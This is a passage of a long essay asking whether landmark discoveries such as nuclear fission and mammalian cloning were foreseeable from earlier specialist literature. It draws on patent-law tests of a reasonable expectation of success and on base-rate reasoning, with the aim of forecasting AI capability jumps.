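# Were landmark scientific surprises visible beforehand in the specialist literature?

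## What would it mean for a discovery to have been visible beforehand?

Nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into large pieces, shocked almost everyone who worked on nuclei. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium atom weighs little more than half as much as a uranium atom, and no known nuclear reaction changed an atom's mass by that much. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, quotes the passage in which they announced the result and wondered whether "a series of strange coincidences" had misled them. Niels Bohr, a leading nuclear theorist, heard the explanation in January 1939 and exclaimed, "Oh, what idiots we have all been!"

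The idea that a nucleus could split had been in print for four years. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had run the same kind of experiment in 1934 and believed it had made elements heavier than uranium. Ida Noddack, a German chemist, objected that Fermi had not ruled out another explanation. She wrote that it was conceivable that "the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments" (English wording from Ptak, 2012).

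Fission was in the literature by 1934 in the sense that a reader could have found a sentence describing it. But calling it "conceivable" meant only that nobody had ruled it out, and physicists at the time thought they more or less had. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, the paper that first explained the Berlin result, Meitner and Frisch (1939) wrote that scientists had considered the formation of much lighter elements before but had always rejected it "for physical reasons".

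Earlier papers also pointed toward Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell; the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes millions of copies of a chosen stretch of DNA; CRISPR gene editing, which cuts DNA at a chosen place; and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Whether those papers amounted to a warning depends on what counts as one. The question matters for AI because governments and laboratories would like notice of the next capability jump, a rise in what AI systems can do that is much larger or earlier than the previous trend suggested. Published research is one of the few places where an outsider could look for signs of one.

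### Four questions

"It was in the literature" runs several claims together. Four questions pull them apart, and the same four apply to each of the five cases:

1. Were the needed results and tools in print?
2. Had anyone stated the possibility?
3. Had anyone given good reason to expect success soon?
4. How strong were the reasons for doubt?

For fission, the answers are roughly "mostly yes", "yes", "no", and "very strong". Someone who hears only the first two will wrongly conclude that the physicists of the 1930s weren't paying attention.

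Even if the answer to both of those questions is yes, a reader could not necessarily have predicted that the discovery would come soon. A writer can state a possibility just by noticing a gap in someone else's argument, as Noddack did. Having the parts in print is stronger evidence, but often nobody can tell whether they will work together without trying. Timing is also hard to predict. A sound idea can wait decades for some dull supporting technique, and a reader who expected the discovery every year in between would have been wrong nearly every time.

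A precursor result is a finding that became public before a breakthrough and supplied part of it or pointed towards it. Fermi's uranium measurements, which showed more kinds of radioactivity than his theory could easily explain, were a precursor result for fission. Noddack's comment was not, because it stated a possibility and reported no new finding. An insider is a researcher who works in the field and reads its specialist papers; the term doesn't imply secret knowledge. We judge visibility by what an insider could have known, since the general public sees almost nothing in technical journals.

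A base rate is how often an event happens across all comparable cases, before one considers any particular sign. A false alarm is a sign that looked like the start of a breakthrough but led nowhere. When the base rate is low, most signs turn out to be false alarms unless they are very reliable. For example, when a US appeals court ruled on a patent for the lung-cancer drug Tarceva, it seemed swayed by evidence that 99.5% of other drugs developed for the same cancer had failed, according to Foley & Lardner's *Federal Circuit Reverses PTAB On Reasonable Expectation Of Success For TARCEVA Patent*. In such a field, an encouraging early result can multiply the odds of success several times, and failure will still be more likely.

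People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. A reader who knows that uranium splits will pick Noddack's sentence out of the chemistry journals of 1934 and overlook the other conjectures from that year that came to nothing.

### Why patent disputes are unusual evidence

Anyone who reconstructs a discovery already knows the outcome. Patent disputes offer partial protection against the resulting hindsight bias. A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, and rivals can challenge it by arguing that the invention was already public or obvious by the time of the application. Judges then have to decide what a competent specialist would have expected on that date, setting aside the invention's later success.

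Both sides also pay people to search the literature, one for every hint of the invention and the other for every expression of doubt. Few historians have that kind of help. PCR and CRISPR both went through such patent disputes. In the PCR case, opponents of the patent produced a grant application and a lecture manuscript from 1969, sixteen years before the first patent filing, according to *T 0078/96* (2003), a ruling by the Boards of Appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO).

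Patent law's vocabulary is useful outside the law. Prior art is everything available to the public before an invention's relevant date, normally the date of the first application. It includes talks and public use as well as print, according to a court ruling summarized in the EPO's *Inventive step* (2017). An invention lacks novelty only if a single earlier disclosure contains all of it. Under the EPO's case law, a reader must also be able to reproduce what was disclosed, so a process that someone had merely sketched on paper does not destroy novelty.

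Obviousness is a stricter test than novelty. Under European law, an invention has an "inventive step" if it was not obvious. A challenger may combine several sources to show obviousness, as the EPO's *Patentability* explains, so an invention whose parts were scattered across five papers can be new and still be obvious. The standard is an imaginary "skilled person" with ordinary competence, access to all the prior art and no special inventiveness. It is not enough that this person could have reached the invention. Judges at Europe's recently founded Unified Patent Court ask whether the skilled person would have reached it, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences*.

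One ground for thinking a discovery was visible beforehand is that a competent specialist, without hindsight, would have had a reasonable expectation that the proposed step would work. Appeal judges at the European Patent Office (EPO) have spent decades distinguishing this from mere hope. The EPO's *Expectation of success, especially in the field of genetic engineering and biotechnology* (2019) collects case law that defines a reasonable expectation as the ability to predict rationally, from what people knew before a project began, that it would succeed "within acceptable time limits". This test is very close to asking whether anyone had given good reason to expect success soon, although the judges who developed it had no interest in forecasting.

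The decisions in that collection distinguish a reasonable expectation of success from mere hope. One board found it reasonable to expect that anastrozole, a drug that had worked better than the older tamoxifen in advanced breast cancer, would bring an improvement in early breast cancer too. Another board considered an attempt to make a DNA copy of the instructions for t-PA, a human protein. The plan was straightforward on paper, but success depended on making the right decision each time the experiment ran into difficulty, and the board held that a specialist setting out on it could only have hoped to succeed. The EPO's current guidance to its examiners, *Inventive step assessment in the field of biotechnology*, makes the same distinction. The test in the United States is similar. *Reasonable Expectation of Success Is Required* (2022), part of the US patent office's manual, says that some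 predictability is necessary but repeats a court's statement that the expectation "need only be reasonable, not absolute".

Patent law also tries to guard against hindsight. The EPO's usual method is to start from the closest prior art, state the technical problem that the invention solved, and only then ask whether the solution was obvious. According to the EPO's *Inventive step*, the main purpose of this method was an objective assessment free of after-the-fact analysis. The EPO's *"Ex post facto" analysis* warns examiners that whoever searched for the earlier documents already knew what the invention was, so the documents together make the path to it look like a series of easy steps. The warning applies equally to anyone writing about missed discoveries.

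### What a ruling cannot settle

A patent ruling still differs from a forecast because it gives a yes or no instead of a probability, and nobody has fixed the probability at which an expectation becomes reasonable. The party attacking the patent bears the burden of proof, at least in the Unified Patent Court's version of the test, so "not obvious" may mean only that the challenger failed to prove its case. An appeal ruling can be even further removed from the evidence. Noonan's *Federal Circuit Affirms PTAB in Appeal of CRISPR Interference* reports that the appeals court in the US dispute over CRISPR explicitly declined to reweigh the evidence.

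The parties to a patent dispute also have a stake in the answer, since the patent's owner gains by making the field look baffling before the invention and a challenger gains by making it look easy. Even honest experts can choose what to stress in favor of the side that pays them.

In 2025, two tribunals judged the same patent on essentially the same evidence and disagreed, which showed how much the definition of success matters. Sanofi held the patent, which covered the drug cabazitaxel for men whose advanced prostate cancer had progressed during or after treatment with a related drug, docetaxel. Before the patent's date, the public record already showed that a large final-stage trial, TROPIC, was close to completion. It also showed that two patients with prostate cancer had responded in part in an early trial of 25 patients with various cancers, and that a mid-stage trial had found activity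 in breast cancer that resisted drugs of the same family.

In June 2025 the EPO's appeal board upheld the patent. It reasoned that success meant meeting the trial's main goal, longer survival, and that nothing public gave good reason to expect that. The EPO's *Abstract on Article 056 EPC for the decision T0136/24 of 03.06.2025* (2025) adds that the board refused to assume automatically that an announced trial would be expected to succeed. The board did not count TROPIC being nearly finished as evidence either way, since outsiders did not know what the organisers were monitoring.

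Six months later, the Munich division of the Unified Patent Court revoked the patent. Its judges agreed that an announced trial proves nothing by itself. But they also counted relief of symptoms as success, and *Diverging Decisions On Inventive Step* (Miah, 2026) explains that the early data and the trial's steady progress were enough to meet that lower standard. *Reasonable expectation of success based on clinical trial disclosure* (Rai, 2026) reports that the Munich judges also had expert testimony that the EPO board had lacked, and that they thought the board's framing of the problem let in hindsight. Sanofi appealed in February 2026 (GreyB, *Sanofi vs. Stada Arzneimittel*, 2026). Whoever wins, a claim that experts "should have expected" a result means little unless it specifies the result. Before Dolly, for instance, a reader of the journals could have had quite different expectations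 about cloning a mammal by any method and cloning one from an adult's cell.

Forecasters and judges also disagree about whether a goal is near when several laboratories are pursuing it. The EPO's boards say that such activity may show that the idea was worth trying, without showing that anyone had reason to expect it to work, and the US judges in the CRISPR case took the same view. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a laboratory can sensibly try at a 2% chance if success would be worth a hundred times the cost of an attempt. But the legal test concerns one skilled person's prospects, while a forecaster wants to know whether anybody will succeed. Ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, have a 40% chance of producing at least one, so an observer should watch such a field closely even though no single team in it should expect to succeed. Attempts are seldom independent,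 though, and if some fact of nature blocks the route, all ten fail.

A forecaster should probably give abandoned and unproven ideas more weight than a court does. In the PCR case, the judges gave little weight to a published scheme that its authors seemed to have dropped. An ordinary specialist choosing a project could reasonably do the same, but a forecaster would want to know why the authors had stopped and whether the obstacle was still there ten years later.

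### The selection problem

Fission, Dolly, PCR, CRISPR and AlphaFold are on the list because they are famous successes, which biases the evidence in a way that no ruling or careful reading can fix. People went back to look for precursors because the work succeeded, and nobody has searched as hard for the precursors of things that never happened.

Suppose, for illustration, that a field has 1,000 bold ideas, that 10 of them will succeed within a decade, and that promising early results come before 9 of the 10 successes and 99 of the 990 failures. A historian who studies the successes finds a warning in 90% of cases and concludes that the signs were there. An insider who sees one of these results at the time can't tell it apart from the other 107, and only 9 of the 108 lead to success, so the idea has about an 8% chance. That is eight times the base rate, which is useful to know, but the odds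 are still eleven to one against the idea.

If the same kind of result accompanied half of the failures instead of a tenth, the historian would still find that 90% of successes had a warning. But the insider's chance would fall to under 2%, making the sign nearly worthless. We cannot tell from five successes, however thoroughly we read their literature, which of those two fields the insiders were working in.

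## What had been published before nuclear fission was recognised?

In the spring of 1934 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Rome were bombarding one element after another with neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered two years before. Other laboratories were firing protons or alpha particles (helium nuclei), which heavy nuclei repelled because all nuclei are positively charged. Neutrons have no charge, so they could enter heavy nuclei without being repelled. Fermi (1934), in *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92*, reported that a small glass tube of beryllium powder and radon gas, giving off about a million neutrons a second, had made 47 of the first 68 elements radioactive.

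Often the nucleus absorbed a neutron and then underwent beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron. This added one to the atomic number, the number of protons, which determines the element. Uranium, with atomic number 92, was the heaviest known element, so the same process ought to turn it into a new one, element 93.

The uranium did become radioactive, but it contained more new radioactive substances than expected. Every radioactive substance has its own half-life, the time in which half of it decays. Fermi could expect one new half-life if the process stopped at element 93, or two if it went on to element 94. He found at least five: about 10 seconds, 40 seconds and 13 minutes, plus two or more between 40 minutes and a day.

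Fermi then tried to identify the substance with the 13-minute half-life. There were far too few atoms to see or weigh, so the group tracked them by their radiation. They dissolved the irradiated uranium in nitric acid, added a manganese salt and precipitated the manganese as a solid. Much of the 13-minute activity came down with it. When they added known radioactive forms of uranium's neighbours, those stayed in the liquid, as did ordinary lead and bismuth. Fermi concluded that the substance was not lead (element 82), bismuth (83) or anything from radon (86) to uranium (92). Chemists expected element 93 to resemble manganese, so the result seemed consistent with element 93.

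The test left out polonium (84) and every element lighter than lead. According to Pearson, Fermi thought he had done more than enough, because physicists firmly believed that a neutron could not knock anything heavier than an alpha particle out of a nucleus. Even so, he wrote in his paper that it was "premature to form any definite hypothesis" about the chain of decays.

### Noddack's objection

Ida Noddack's reply, "Über das Element 93" ("On Element 93"), came out later that year in *Angewandte Chemie*, a chemistry journal that most physicists did not know. *Fissão nuclear e transurânicos em nove traduções* (Cordeiro, Ferreira and Soares, 2025) translates it in full. Most of the reply concerns chemical technique. Noddack asked why Fermi had skipped polonium and stopped at lead, and wrote that he should have compared his new substance with all the known elements. She dissolved traces of nearly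 every stable element in nitric acid and repeated the manganese step. Titanium, niobium, tungsten, platinum and several others precipitated almost completely, as did polonium, so precipitation with manganese proved very little.

Then came the passage that made the paper famous. One could equally well assume, she wrote, that neutrons cause kinds of reaction that nobody had seen with protons or alpha particles. A heavy nucleus might break into several large pieces, which would be "isotopes of known elements but would not be neighbors of the irradiated element", in the English wording given by Garscadden (2017), in *Explaining a few discoveries*. (Isotopes are forms of one element with different numbers of neutrons.)

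The idea of fission appeared in one sentence of Noddack's 1934 article, which criticised careless claims to new elements. She proposed no mechanism for the break-up of the nucleus and never looked for the pieces. The article also refuted another man's claim to have found element 93. Noddack had analysed his sample, which contained tungsten and vanadium.

Emilio Segrè, a member of Fermi's group, recalled that the laboratories in Rome, Berlin and Paris all knew Ida Noddack's 1934 article (Segrè, in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*). Fermi's group later ruled out polonium, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, but did not follow up her suggestion that the nucleus might have broken up.

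Besides Noddack, Aristid von Grosse, a chemist in Chicago, published two objections. He wrongly argued that Fermi had really found protactinium, element 91. He also suggested, correctly, that elements 93 and 94 might belong to a second family of rare earths and so would not resemble manganese. Holden (1989), in *A Brief History of the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, reports that Otto Hahn and Lise Meitner in Berlin took up the uranium problem to check the protactinium claim. Apparently nobody active in the field read the articles about rare earths until after the discovery of fission. An insider collecting objections in 1934 would have found at least three, but the best radiochemists chose to pursue the mistaken one.

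### Four years of anomalies

Fermi's group stopped working on uranium in 1935, and his tentative suggestion of an element 93 came to be accepted as fact. For example, a Science News headline that May read *Element 93 Discovery Is Now Confirmed by American* (1935). Hahn, Meitner and the chemist Fritz Strassmann in Berlin, and Irène Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, took over the work.

In 1936 Strassmann claimed to have found barium in irradiated uranium. Meitner, the team's physicist, told him something like "Leave that to us physicists, and throw your results in the garbage can." Pearson takes the story from a 1981 book on Strassmann's life and cites no paper from the time. If Strassmann never published the result, nobody outside the team could have read the best early evidence for fission.

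The next problem did appear in print. By 1937 the Berlin team had at least nine different decays to explain, all supposedly from uranium and the elements just beyond it. To explain them, the team proposed that some nuclei with the same numbers of protons and neutrons could exist in several long-lived states, called isomers, each decaying at its own rate. Hahn and Meitner had discovered isomerism themselves, so the proposal was respectable, but it required nuclei with two such states in addition to the normal one, which nobody had ever seen. It also required long chains of beta decays. Holden notes that in the known heavy elements, an alpha decay usually followed after at most two beta decays. Meitner herself found the long chains disturbing.

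In Paris, Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić wrapped their irradiated uranium in copper foil to block the weaker radiation from uranium's natural decay products. This revealed a substance with a 3.5-hour half-life that the Berlin team had missed. At first they thought it resembled thorium. Then they found that it precipitated with lanthanum (element 57) and took it for actinium (element 89), which belongs to the same chemical group. By July 1938 they had ruled out actinium as well. They wrote that the substance had the properties of lanthanum, and that they could separate the two only by fractional crystallisation, a slow process of repeatedly growing and removing crystals.

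The substance that Joliot-Curie and Savić were studying was lanthanum. Segrè suspects that their sample also contained yttrium, another product of fission, and that they were separating the two from each other. Their paper came closer to fission than anything else in print before December 1938. Hahn thought Joliot-Curie had got her chemistry wrong, and he set out to correct it.

Hahn and Strassmann repeated the work and found several radioactive substances that precipitated with barium. They took these for radium (element 88), which belongs to the same chemical group as barium. But uranium could turn into radium only by losing two alpha particles, and physicists did not believe that a slow neutron could cause that. Sime (2015) reports in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission* that Meitner, who was Jewish by descent and had fled to Sweden in July, urgently asked them to test the radium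 more thoroughly.

The test was again fractional crystallisation. When barium bromide crystallises from a solution containing a little radium, the radium collects in the first crystals. Hahn and Strassmann ran the procedure with known radium isotopes, which behaved as expected, and then with a mixture of one of those isotopes and their new substance. The known radium became concentrated, while the new substance stayed evenly spread through the barium. In *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, Hahn and Strassmann (1939) concluded that as chemists they had to call the new substance barium. They also noticed that a barium nucleus of mass 138 and a nucleus of element 43 of mass 101 add up to 239, the mass of a uranium nucleus plus one neutron.

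Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann submitted their paper reporting barium in neutron-irradiated uranium on 22 December 1938. Twelve days earlier, Fermi had received the Nobel Prize in Physics, in part for demonstrating "new radioactive elements". The 13-minute substance he had assigned to element 93 was actually element 43, now called technetium, which behaves chemically like manganese, as element 93 was expected to.

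### The pulses on the detector

Physicists had a much quicker way to find fission than chemistry. The fragments fly apart with great energy and are easy to detect with an ionisation chamber, a gas-filled detector that gives an electrical pulse when a charged particle passes through. Fermi's group had irradiated uranium with neutrons in front of such a chamber. They were looking for alpha particles from new short-lived substances, so they covered the uranium with thin aluminium foil to stop its ordinary, less energetic alpha particles. The foil also stopped the fragments, because their large electric charge made them lose energy quickly. The group did not publish the negative result, which Segrè says is in the notebooks of his colleague Edoardo Amaldi.

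Other laboratories had the same bad luck. At Cambridge, Chadwick and Maurice Goldhaber used a foil for the same purpose. In Berlin, Gottfried von Droste was looking for alpha particles when the trace on his oscilloscope occasionally went off the screen. He blamed electrostatic trouble and, according to Holden, fixed the problem with a foil. Segrè had heard that a group in Zurich saw the large pulses and blamed the detector.

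These stories come largely from recollections, some of them second-hand, and retelling may have embellished them. But they suggest that an insider in 1938 could read much less than the laboratories had collectively recorded. They also suggest that seeing a fission pulse wasn't enough to recognise fission, since Segrè doubted that the Rome group would have understood one.

### Why a nucleus could not split

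Nobody had seen anything heavier than an alpha particle leave a nucleus, and theory seemed to explain why. A positively charged fragment and the rest of the nucleus repel each other, but at very short range the attractive nuclear force is stronger, which creates a barrier to the fragment's escape. In 1928 the physicist George Gamow used quantum mechanics to show that a particle has a small chance of passing through this barrier even when it lacks the energy to go over it. His theory accounted well for alpha decay.

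The chance of a nucleus breaking into two pieces falls exponentially as the product of their charges rises. That product is 2 × 90 = 180 when uranium emits an alpha particle and 46 × 46 = 2,116 when it splits into equal halves. According to Pearson, Gamow's theory implies that uranium struck by slow neutrons is about 10<sup>-453</sup> times as likely to split evenly as to emit an alpha particle, which is effectively zero. A physicist who rejected Noddack's idea in 1934 was relying on the most successful nuclear theory then available.

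The calculation assumed that the neutron strikes a ready-made cluster of protons and neutrons and knocks it out, leaving the rest of the nucleus unchanged. In 1936 Niels Bohr replaced this idealised picture with a model in which the neutron's energy spreads quickly through the whole target, forming a "compound nucleus". This nucleus stays together until enough energy happens to collect on one piece for it to escape. However, an escaping fragment would still have to get through the same barrier, so Bohr's model still did not allow for fission.

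### What pointed the other way

At the end of the 1920s, Gamow had also suggested that a nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid held together by surface tension. Stuewer (2013), in *An Act of Creation*, describes two research traditions that grew out of this idea. Physicists in Germany used the drop model to calculate the masses of nuclei, while Bohr's group in Copenhagen studied how a nucleus responds when something hits it.

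Published research on nuclear masses already implied that splitting a uranium nucleus would release energy. A nucleus weighs slightly less than its protons and neutrons would weigh separately, and the difference corresponds to its binding energy, the energy needed to pull it apart. Binding energy per particle is greatest near iron and declines towards uranium. Werner Heisenberg presented a curve showing this at a conference in Brussels in October 1933, months before Fermi bombarded uranium, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker published an improved formula for binding energy in 1935.

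In round modern figures, each particle in uranium has a binding energy of about 7.6 million electronvolts (MeV), and each particle in the middle-sized nuclei that uranium splits into has about 8.4 MeV. Uranium plus a neutron contains 239 particles, so the split releases:

(8.4 − 7.6) MeV × 239 ≈ 190 MeV

This is close to the usual figure of about 200 MeV, and dozens of times the energy of an alpha particle from uranium. Anyone with the 1933 curve could have roughly calculated it. Pearson finds no sign that anyone appreciated the point before 1939.

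But the sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same curve implies that splitting a lead nucleus would also release a great deal of energy, and slow neutrons don't split lead. Fission depended on whether uranium could get over the barrier, and working that out required the Copenhagen research on nuclei in motion. Bohr expected that increasingly violent collisions would make a heavy nucleus lose one particle, then several, and at around a thousand MeV suffer "an explosion of the whole nucleus". He did not consider that it might split in two. When he and Fritz Kalckar analysed the vibrations of a nucleus in 1937, they treated it like an elastic solid because they judged liquid-like changes of shape unlikely.

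Katharine Way, a graduate student of John Wheeler's in North Carolina, probably came closest to fission in theory. She applied the liquid-drop model to spinning nuclei and found that her equations had no solution when the nucleus carried enough charge and spun fast enough, a result she presented in New York in 1938. Because the model also gave wrong values for the magnetism of nuclei, she and Wheeler concluded that it did not apply in such cases, rather than that such a nucleus falls apart. Wheeler gave roughly this account in 1977, but in his autobiography two decades later he wrote, "Had we followed her lead, we might have thought of fission". Shells and Pebbles' *The Discovery of Fission and Katharine Way* (2025) traces how the claim grew, and notes that Way's own paper, printed a few months after the discovery, did not claim an earlier insight.

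Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch combined the two traditions over Christmas 1938. Meitner had been at the Brussels conference and knew the nuclear masses well enough to work from memory. Frisch worked in Bohr's institute and had drawn the illustrations for Bohr's lectures. On a walk in Kungälv, Sweden, they discussed Hahn's news about barium and pictured the uranium nucleus as a drop that stretches, narrows at the waist and divides. Electric repulsion between the protons works against surface tension, and Frisch estimated that the two would cancel out at an atomic number of about 100. Uranium, at 92, is close to that limit, so the modest energy a single neutron brings could be enough to split it. Because the whole nucleus changes shape, no ready-made fragment has to pass through the barrier.

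Meitner calculated an energy release of about 200 MeV from the masses, and Frisch got about the same from the repulsion between the two halves. Back in Copenhagen, Frisch put uranium in an ionisation chamber and saw the large pulses on 13 January 1939. Meitner and Frisch submitted their explanation, which used hardly any new physics, on 16 January, little more than three weeks after they first discussed the barium.

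### Rutherford, Szilard and nuclear power

Before anyone bombarded uranium with neutrons, some physicists had been asking the broader question of whether nuclei could ever supply useful energy. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the most eminent nuclear physicist in Britain, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists him with Einstein and Bohr as proved wrong.

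The meaning of Rutherford's remark is disputed. He may have been describing the experiments of the day, in which most of the particles fired at a target missed the nuclei and the apparatus used far more energy than it released. The remark was correct about that method. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately took the prospect more seriously and advised a senior British defence official to keep an eye on it. If so, a reader who took the remark as a forecast would have misunderstood him.

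In London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and, by his own account, was annoyed by it. He soon realised that if some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, each reaction could set off two more, and the process would multiply without any further supply of particles. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He spent years looking for a suitable element and did not find one. On 21 December 1938, the day before Hahn and Strassmann submitted their paper on barium, he wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it drop the patent.

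By the end of 1934, Szilard had described what a nuclear explosive would need, and Noddack had described the reaction that would provide it. Pearson thinks Szilard would surely have pursued Noddack's idea if he had heard of it, but she had published in a journal for chemists, and Szilard's patent was unavailable to readers. When the news about uranium reached Szilard in January 1939, he understood at once what it meant.

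### Could someone have found fission in 1935?

Segrè and Amaldi both thought fission could have been recognised earlier, and Pearson largely agrees. The practical argument is strong, because Frisch's experiment was no harder in 1935 than in 1939. Pearson believes that if physicists had taken Noddack a little more seriously, someone would eagerly have done it, if only to prove her wrong. Segrè found it astounding that she made no attempt herself. But he said it would have been easy "if any of us had really grasped its importance". Nobody had, and grasping it was most of the difficulty.

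Sime objects that accounts like Pearson's blame the physicists alone. Chemists had also made a mistake by placing element 93 under rhenium, in manganese's column of the periodic table. As long as leading radiochemists were certain they had found elements beyond uranium, physicists had no pressing reason to rethink the nucleus. This seems right for the early years. If Fermi's group had expected element 93 to behave like a rare earth, as von Grosse suggested, the resemblance to manganese would have counted against their claim instead of for it.

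Pearson (2015), replying in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, grants that the element was in the wrong place but doubts that correcting this would have changed the outcome. Fermi also failed to follow up the excess of half-lives, which was a warning that something more complicated than neutron capture was going on. That reply is fair, but the excess could also have come from isomers, impurities or poor separation, and those who knew the chemistry best preferred these explanations to a new kind of reaction.

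People often blame Noddack's reputation for the neglect of her idea. In 1925 she and her colleagues had announced two new elements, rhenium and element 43, which they called masurium. Others confirmed rhenium, but nobody could confirm masurium. Segrè suggested in a 1967 interview that this had made the Rome group wary of her. Holden replies that the matter was not settled until Segrè himself helped discover element 43 in 1937, too late to affect a judgement made in 1934. That reply goes a little too far, since people can distrust a claim long before anyone disproves it. Yet the Noddacks received Nobel nominations throughout the mid-1930s, and Hahn and Strassmann still used the symbol for masurium in their calculation in December 1938. Cordeiro and colleagues consider the lack of a coherent physical explanation the most solid reason for the neglect, and the evidence supports them. Strassmann's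 barium result was also disregarded, even though he was a respected member of the Berlin team.

So an earlier discovery of fission was possible, and perhaps likely if one foil had been left off and someone had trusted the detector. But that depended on luck in the laboratory, and the possibility gave a reader of journals in 1935 no reason to expect fission.

### The four questions

Neutron sources, methods of chemical separation and ionisation chambers had been described in print from the start, as had a curve from which anyone could estimate the energy fission would release. By the summer of 1938, Bohr had published his compound-nucleus model and the Paris group had reported a product resembling lanthanum. The decisive results were missing from the literature. Two that might have served, Strassmann's first detection of barium and the large ionisation pulses, seem to have gone unpublished.

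Noddack had stated the possibility of fission in 1934, in one sentence and without a mechanism. Nobody had given good reason to expect that it would soon be confirmed. The accepted account of uranium needed a new exception every year, so an attentive insider in the autumn of 1938 could reasonably have predicted that it would soon fail, but would have had much less reason to expect fission to replace it.

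In 1934 physicists had very strong reasons to doubt that a nucleus could split into large fragments, since both experience and calculation ruled it out. By 1937 those reasons were weaker than specialists realised. Bohr's model had undermined the picture of nuclear reactions on which the calculation rested, but physicists still treated the conclusion as settled, and nobody worked out how a nucleus as highly charged as uranium's would behave if it were a liquid drop struck by a neutron.

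## What had been published before Dolly the sheep?

In 1938, the German embryologist Hans Spemann proposed replacing the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with the nucleus of a specialised cell. (A cell's nucleus holds nearly all its genes.) If the egg grew into a whole animal, the specialised cell must have kept every gene needed to build one. Travis (1997), in *A Fantastical Experiment*, reports that Spemann called the idea "fantastical", and nobody then had the tools to try it.

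Dolly, born at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh in July 1996, came from the experiment Spemann had proposed, with an udder cell from a six-year-old ewe as the donor. Unlike Noddack's sentence about splitting nuclei, which led to no published experiments for four years, Spemann's proposal led to decades of them, so a reader in early 1996 had a long record to judge by.

### How nuclear transfer works

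Spemann's experiment is now known as nuclear transfer. The embryologist Ian Wilmut, the cell biologist Keith Campbell and their colleagues at Roslin did it in five steps:

1. They collected an unfertilised egg from a ewe and sucked out its chromosomes through a fine glass pipette.
2. They placed the donor cell against the emptied egg.
3. They applied pulses of electricity, which fused the two cells and started the egg developing, as a sperm normally would.
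4. They left most of the embryos to grow for six days in the tied-off oviduct of a living sheep.
5. They moved embryos that had developed far enough into surrogate mothers.

The lamb is a clone of the animal that supplied the donor cell, except for a few dozen genes outside the nucleus, which come from the egg.

The procedure is much easier with a donor cell from an early embryo, because such a cell can still give rise to any part of the body. As an embryo grows, its cells differentiate, or specialise. A nerve cell, for example, keeps the genes for nerve tissue active and silences those for muscle. Biologists long wondered whether cells merely switched off the genes they did not need or lost them for good, which would make it impossible to clone an adult.

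Even if the donor cell still has all its genes, the egg has to reset them, a process biologists call reprogramming. Rossant explains in *The Science of Animal Cloning* that proteins from the egg must replace the donor cell's regulatory proteins before the embryo needs to use its genes. At first an embryo lives on material that its mother stored in the egg. Mouse embryos switch on their own genes at the two-cell stage and sheep embryos only at the 8- to 16-cell stage, so a sheep egg has more time to reset the donor's genes.

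The two cells must also be at compatible stages of the cell cycle. A cell copies its DNA before it divides, and in the usual procedure the egg makes an incoming nucleus copy its DNA whether or not it has already done so. If the nucleus has already copied its DNA, it ends up with too much, which will probably damage its chromosomes.

### Frogs

Robert Briggs and Thomas King first made nuclear transfer work in 1952. They put nuclei from early frog embryos into eggs, which developed into tadpoles. Nuclei from the body cells of somewhat older embryos failed, which suggested that cells lost their potential early.

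In 1962 John Gurdon at Oxford reported adult frogs grown from eggs that had been given nuclei from the gut cells of tadpoles. *25th Anniversary of Cloning by Somatic-Cell Nuclear Transfer* (Alberio and Wolf, 2021) puts his success rate at only about 1%. In 1975 he and his colleagues used skin cells from adult frogs. More than 99% of these cells were making keratin, a protein typical of skin, so there was little doubt that they had specialised. About 4% of the transferred nuclei produced swimming tadpoles, but none became a frog. In the 1980s an American group raised tadpoles from the red blood cells of an adult frog, but they died halfway through metamorphosis.

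A skin cell nucleus that can produce a tadpole must still have the genes for muscle, gut and eyes. Rossant writes that biologists had accepted by the early 1970s that specialising does not permanently change most of a cell's DNA. They also had a plausible explanation for the failures. A frog's egg starts dividing within about an hour, far too soon for the nucleus of a slowly dividing adult cell to get ready, and its chromosomes are damaged. But the success rate fell as the donor got older, and nobody had raised an adult animal from an adult's cell, so a sceptic could reasonably think that some final, irreversible change prevented it.

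### Mice

Early work on mammals mostly used mice and had poor results. In experiments published in 1969, nuclei from adult cells did not even swell or divide after fusion with fertilised mouse eggs.

In 1981 Karl Illmensee and Peter Hoppe announced that they had produced three live mice by injecting eggs with nuclei from the inner cell mass, the cluster of cells in an early embryo that develops into the body. James McGrath and Davor Solter then devised a more efficient method, which fused the nucleus into the egg. First and Prather report that neither McGrath and Solter nor others could repeat the 1981 result. Galli and Lazzari (2024), in *40 years of AETE*, call Illmensee's paper "controversial", and the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that some people still suspected fraud. A reader who took the three mice as the start of mammal cloning would have been misled.

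McGrath and Solter's own results with older embryos were discouraging. When they swapped nuclei between one-cell embryos, about 90% reached the blastocyst stage, the hollow ball of cells that forms before an embryo implants in the womb. *Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development* (McGrath and Solter, 1984) reported that nuclei from two-cell embryos could still support development to about that stage, but nuclei from four-cell embryos, eight-cell embryos and the inner cell mass could not. McGrath and Solter concluded, "The cloning of mammals by simple nuclear transfer is biologically impossible" (quoted by Philippidis in *"Eureka Moment" Helped Researchers Make History 20 Years Ago*).

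The experiments supported a much narrower claim. McGrath and Solter had tested only one species, which turned out to be unusually difficult, and they had put the nuclei into fertilised eggs. By 1986 other researchers had also shown that whole cells from mouse embryos as late as the early blastocyst could still form any tissue if mixed with other embryo cells. Rossant points out that the failures therefore could not have come from permanent damage to the genes.

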